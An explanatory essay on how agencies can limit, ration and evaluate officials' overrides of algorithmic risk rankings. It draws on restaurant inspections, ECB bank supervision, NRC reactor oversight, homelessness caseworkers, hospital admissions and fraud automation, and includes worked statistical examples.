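Stephen Goldsmith, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a light limit on restaurant inspectors' discretion in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion*. He wanted cities to adopt "documented exceptions", a term credited to the law professor William Simon. An inspector who finds that a rule does not fit the situation may depart from it, but must record the decision and what they did instead.

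The essay is undated, but it mentions a recently completed pilot in Chicago, which Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) reported that May. Chicago had about three dozen inspectors for more than 15,000 establishments. Over two months, they first visited the establishments that a forecast rated riskiest, and they found critical violations an average of 7.5 days sooner. Goldsmith worried that inspectors with such good tools would still have to follow rigid checklists once they arrived.

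Goldsmith was writing about exceptions to inspection rules, not to rankings. An inspector who overrides a ranking should also record which restaurant comes off the list, because otherwise nobody can work out what was lost by overriding the ranking.

Recording overrides also takes time away from inspections. Suppose that inspectors in the imaginary city override 60 of their 200 visits a quarter, and that each record takes ten minutes. That adds up to ten hours, enough for five two-hour inspections. Near the bottom of the list, where about 28% of restaurants have a serious violation, five inspections would find about 1.4. The average override therefore has to raise the chance of finding a serious violation by more than 2 percentage points to make up for the time spent recording it.

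Bank supervisors in the euro area must give reasons for changing a score and keep the change small. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 110 banking groups and scores each from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk). According to the ECB's *Supervisory methodology 2025* (2025), supervisors start from an automated score, may raise or lower it within a set range, and document each step. The ECB calls this "constrained judgement". Bobeică and Oprică explain in *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* that, under rules dating from 2015, supervisors can improve a score by one notch or worsen it by two.

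Those limits leave supervisors a lot of discretion. In data from 2016 to 2024, Bobeică and Oprică found that judgement contributed almost as much to changes in banks' overall scores as the automatic score did. Supervisors across the euro area shared some habits, such as giving extra weight to credit risk, but most of the adjustment was specific to the bank. Judgement also made the scores steadier from year to year. That could mean supervisors were ignoring noise in the data, or that they were slow to react to real changes. The study measures how supervisors use judgement, so it can't show which explanation is right.

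### A supervisor's approval

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, makes exceptions much harder to obtain. It sets each reactor's level of oversight using a table called the Action Matrix, which combines inspection findings and performance indicators. Departing from the table is much like overriding a risk score, although the table is a set of rules.

Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a regional office that wants to deviate must write a memo describing the plant's problems, the response the table prescribes, the proposed alternative and the reasons for it. The head of the reactor office must agree, and the agency's most senior staff official must approve. The NRC then publishes the memo. A deviation changes the NRC's response to a plant but not the plant's rating, so anyone can compare the two.

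The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations*, last updated in March 2021, lists 23 deviations since 2000, about one a year. Judging by the descriptions, 17 increased oversight and six reduced or postponed it. At Waterford in 2006, for example, an indicator for an emergency cooling system turned red, the worst rating. Staff judged the real risk very low and dropped the extensive inspection the table prescribed.

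This procedure suits nuclear plants, where a wrong response can have serious consequences and exceptions are rare. It would be too slow for a food inspector who has just found a van full of warm meat. Even a quick approval takes up a supervisor's time, and the supervisor may not check the override carefully. A report for ACUS on how agencies apply their own guidance lists the time needed to evaluate departures and superiors' motives for backing their subordinates among the obstacles to flexibility. Requiring approval may also discourage good overrides, as it seemed to in Allegheny County. For routine inspections, an agency could let overrides go ahead and have a supervisor review a random tenth of them afterwards.

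### A fixed number of overrides

An agency can also give inspectors a quota of overrides. If the city reserves 20 of its 200 visits for inspectors' own choices, it misses at most the six or so violations it would have found at the last 20 restaurants on the list. The quota also makes inspectors decide which of their suspicions matter most.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how someone should spend such a quota. In their model, a caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period a rule gives some scarce help to the household in the worst position, but another household might benefit more. The caseworker sees how much an override would gain and either uses one or saves it. The best policy is to override when

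gain now ≥ (value of having k overrides later) − (value of having k − 1 overrides later)

where k is the number left. The right-hand side is what the caseworker gives up by using one today.

Suppose a food inspector has two weeks left to use one discretionary visit. In half of all weeks, the inspector gets a tip about a restaurant more worth visiting than the one it would replace. Switching to that restaurant is equally likely to avoid an extra $1,800 or $2,200 in harm. Saving the visit for next week is therefore worth $1,000 on average, so the inspector should use it this week on either kind of tip.

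Now suppose that 40% of weeks bring a tip worth $500 and 10% bring one worth $8,000. Waiting is still worth $1,000 on average, but the inspector should now ignore a $500 tip, so the chance of using the visit this week falls from 50% to 10%.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain from overriding by the same amount doesn't change how often the best policy uses an override, because the value of waiting rises in proportion. The distribution of gains does matter, since inspectors should use their overrides steadily when most gains are similar but save them when a few are enormous. In a simulation with 20 periods and five overrides, the caseworker saved most of the overrides for the final periods if very large gains were possible.

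An agency that guards against rare disasters should therefore not cut the quota just because inspectors have used little of it by June. It should also expect a rush at the end of the year, when unused overrides are about to expire and any gain justifies using one. Adding a few overrides each month would make the rush smaller.

The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm to override, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to their usual choices and counted departures from its predictions. When 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) had moved out of transitional housing in the past week, the odds that a caseworker would withhold a place the tree predicted were 19% lower. The odds of any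 departure from the tree's predictions were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

These patterns fit the model, but other explanations fit too. The researchers point out that households that had waited over a weekend may have been in worse shape, which would give caseworkers more reason to depart from their usual choices on Mondays. The caseworkers also had no fixed quota, and the records do not show how much any override gained. The model assumes that caseworkers see each gain correctly, so although it can help an agency ration overrides, the agency still has to find out whether its inspectors' judgement is good.

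### Overrides in one direction

Some agencies might let inspectors override the algorithm to add scrutiny but not to reduce it, much as the FDA lets investigators extend a one-day visit. The agency would then see how every override turned out. But this cannot work with a full inspection list, because each added restaurant displaces another. The city would have to fill 180 places from the ranking and leave 20 open for inspectors' additions.

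A strict ban on downward overrides also wastes visits. An inspector who knows that a restaurant has closed would still have to drive there, so the agency should at least allow corrections that a clerk can confirm. It should also track who receives the extra visits, because if inspectors can only add visits, any prejudice they have will always mean more inspections for somebody. The ECB's range is a compromise, since supervisors can move a score in either direction, but further towards caution.

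### Inspecting the displaced cases

Whichever limits an agency chooses, it needs to know whether inspectors' picks turn up violations more often than the cases they displace. A 26% hit rate for the picks is a gain if the displaced restaurants' rate would have been 18%, but a loss if it would have been 35%. Violations are recorded only at restaurants that are inspected (the selective labels problem), so the agency has to inspect some of the displaced restaurants to learn their rate.

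To run such a trial, a city would have inspectors write down, before any visit, the restaurant they want to add and the one it would replace. The city would then inspect both. The inspectors who visit should not know which restaurant a colleague added, or they may search harder there. Sadilek and colleagues used this precaution in Las Vegas and Chicago.

Suppose that another imaginary city, where violations are rarer, does this for a year. The 100 override picks yield 26 violations and the 100 displaced restaurants yield 18. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its margin of error is

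1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points. The overrides may really have gained 19 points, or they may have lost 3. One season therefore proves nothing either way. The Hangzhou trial by Wang and colleagues was this size too.

If the city continues and the two rates stay the same, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

| Years | Pairs inspected | Gap | Margin of error | Likely range of the true gap |
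|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 11.4 | −3 to 19 |
| 2 | 200 | 8 | 8.1 | 0 to 16 |
| 3 | 300 | 8 | 6.6 | 1 to 15 |
| 5 | 500 | 8 | 5.1 | 3 to 13 |

The observed gap will vary, so the city needs about 420 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8, by the same formula as for the plant valves. Collecting that many would take more than four years. By then the city may have refitted its model and replaced half its inspectors, in which case the early results would describe a different system. Three similar cities running the same trial together could finish in about a year and a half.

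The trial requires 100 extra visits a year. The city could avoid these visits by tossing a coin for each pair of restaurants and inspecting only the one the coin selects. However, this cancels half of the overrides, including some that concern real danger. The city should exempt urgent cases from the coin toss, though the result will then apply only to non-urgent cases.

The same results are too imprecise to rank inspectors or to decide which of them should have more freedom to override. Some judges did beat the bail algorithm, so an agency has good reason to look for inspectors who could do the same. But if ten inspectors contribute ten pairs each, the margin of error for each inspector is about 36 points. Even if all ten had the same skill and a true gain of 8 points, the luckiest would typically appear to gain about 36 points and the unluckiest to lose about 20.

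The city can still use the comparison to look for real differences between inspectors. By chance alone, their results should have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a much wider spread would suggest such differences. The city can also check whether inspectors who do well one year do well the next, just as the bail judges who did better on one half of their cases also did better on the other half.

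This kind of trial needs an outcome that someone can check, and a penalty doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues designed their admissions experiment for decisions like this. An agency with two equally good models could copy it by randomly choosing which model's score officials see before they set a penalty. The agency would learn how much the score influences officials, but not whether the penalties are right.

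### Cases that look the same to the algorithm

An agency may also want to know whether its inspectors have useful information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that matches cases that are alike in the data the algorithm uses, then checks whether the expert's judgement still predicts the outcome.

Researchers applied this method to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut between 2014 and 2018. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine, then swapped the doctors' decisions about whether to admit them.

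Suppose the doctor admitted one patient of a pair and sent the other home, and the first turned out to need urgent treatment while the second recovered. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong. If doctors had no information beyond the nine facts, swaps would improve the decisions as often as they made them worse. In 1,000 pairs with identical facts, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. It made no difference in the rest, for example because the doctor had treated both patients alike. Chance would almost never produce a split of 42 to 2, so the doctors must have known something relevant that the score does not include, perhaps from asking about blood-thinning drugs.

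Overall, the doctors were no more accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors. Experts can therefore have valuable information and still make worse decisions than a formula. If inspectors are like these doctors, an agency should collect their opinions but might not want to let them make the final decision.

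A city could run the test on pairs of restaurants with the same past violations, complaints and time since the last visit. An inspector would mark the restaurants that seem suspicious, and a colleague who had not seen the marks would inspect them all. The test would count only the pairs in which the inspector marked one restaurant and exactly one had a violation. If the inspector marked the right restaurant in 30 of 40 such pairs, luck would be a poor explanation, because random guessing would do that well only about once in 1,000 tries.

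In the hospital study, the researchers could see what happened to most patients whichever way the doctor decided, because the hospitals recorded whether a patient they had sent home came back. An agency has no such record for restaurants nobody visits, so it needs the extra inspections. If a score uses hundreds of facts, almost no two firms will be identical, so the agency can pair firms with the same score instead. That will show whether inspectors add anything to this score, but a better formula might have found the same information in the data.

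### From overrides to a better model

If inspectors have useful information, the agency can put it into the model. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort cases into groups within which no available formula can predict the outcome much better than chance. Within each group, they use past results to estimate how much weight to give the expert's opinion. If the opinion has not tracked the outcome in that group, they give it no weight.

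Suppose 200 restaurants have scores close to 28%, and 56 of them have a serious violation. Inspectors had marked 50 of the 200 as suspicious, and 25 of those were in violation, compared with 31 of the other 150. Using these marks, the model can give the suspicious restaurants a 50% chance of violation and the others about 21%. The average Brier score improves from 0.202 to 0.185. Among restaurants with scores near 60%, inspectors' suspicions might predict nothing, and the model would then give them no weight.

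In a study of chest X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that the algorithms were at least as accurate as the radiologists on average. Human judgement could still improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify that group in advance. An agency using this approach would spend inspectors' time on the kinds of firm where their opinions have proved useful.

If inspectors often drop chain restaurants and analysts record each dropped case as clean, a model trained on those records will learn to predict that chains are clean from the inspectors' choices rather than from evidence about hygiene. The agency should therefore record each override as an opinion, with the inspector's reason, and record whether a violation was present only when an inspection has checked.

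After each deviation from its rules, the NRC requires staff to report what caused it and whether the guidance should change. Several deviations, including one in 2005 at Davis-Besse, the reactor with the corroded lid, had kept plants under closer watch after they recovered from serious problems. The NRC then revised its manual so that regional offices could do this without requesting a deviation.

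### Random visits and old evidence

All these checks measure past performance, and a model that worked last year may not work now. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, considers systems that approve some payments automatically, block others and send the rest to an analyst. Deng proves that no one can guarantee the current error rate of the automatic decisions from past data alone.

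The proof uses two hypothetical worlds with identical records up to today. In one, every payment the system approves today is honest, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. Because the records are the same in both, no calculation based on them can rule out the second world.

Checking a random sample of recent payments helps, but the agency must also assume a limit on how fast things can change. Roughly,

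error rate now ≤ (upper limit from the sample) + (fastest possible rise per day) × (average age of the sample in days)

In one of Deng's examples, auditors had checked 6,643 approved payments and found 85 frauds. The upper limit for the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, but the checks were 15 days old on average. The system could therefore keep approving payments up to the same score only if the fraud rate was rising by no more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. The sample can't show whether it was, so a manager has to judge whether that is believable.

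The share of decisions an agency can automate depends heavily on how quickly it assumes the error rate will rise. In simulated audits of online payments, the system could approve 84% automatically if managers assumed no change, but only 5% if they allowed the error rate to rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted level. More auditing helps only up to a point, because each audit uses staff time that automation was meant to save. People had to review 27% of payments when they audited 5% of the automatic decisions, 23% when they audited 10%, and 38% when they audited 30%.

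An agency that doesn't visit a low-ranked restaurant in effect approves it automatically. The city could set aside 20 visits a quarter for unflagged restaurants chosen at random, which inspectors may not swap for others. At the earlier rates, inspectors would find one or two violations on these visits instead of about six, so the city would find four or five fewer than the 90 it now finds each quarter.

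After a year it would have 80 random results. If six were violations, the true rate among unflagged restaurants could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. That range is too wide for fine adjustments, but the results would reveal a serious failure, such as a new kind of kitchen that the score always rates as safe. The same visits could supply cases for the test by Alur and colleagues if inspectors record their suspicions first.

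### Lost skill and invented reasons

An inspector who always follows the list may gradually stop noticing what it leaves out, as Recht and Karanicolas warned. The harm would be hard to see at first, because override rates would fall, and that could equally mean that the model had improved.

To tell the difference, an agency could ask inspectors each year to judge a sample of firms before seeing the scores, then promptly tell them what the inspections found. It could use the same judgements to repeat the matched-pairs test. If an inspector who was right in 30 of 40 informative pairs is right in only 22 of 40 the next year, chance could just barely explain the fall, and the agency should look into it.

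Rules that require a reason create a different problem, because inspectors soon learn which reasons their managers accept. The inspectors who added 60 restaurants because staff had walked out found violations at 24 of them. Suppose that the next year they give the same reason 180 times and find violations at 36. If 60 of these restaurants were as good a choice as the first year's, inspectors found violations at only 12 of the other 120, or 10%. Walkouts were a sound reason to inspect, but inspectors have started citing them for restaurants they wanted to visit anyway. The agency can check this by asking at each visit whether anyone had walked out.

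Some skilled inspectors recognise trouble without being able to name what they noticed, and a form that lists only ten approved reasons for overriding forces them to make something up. Inspectors would answer more honestly if "I can't say why" were one of the options. The agency could then count how often they find a violation on those visits, as it does for every other reason.
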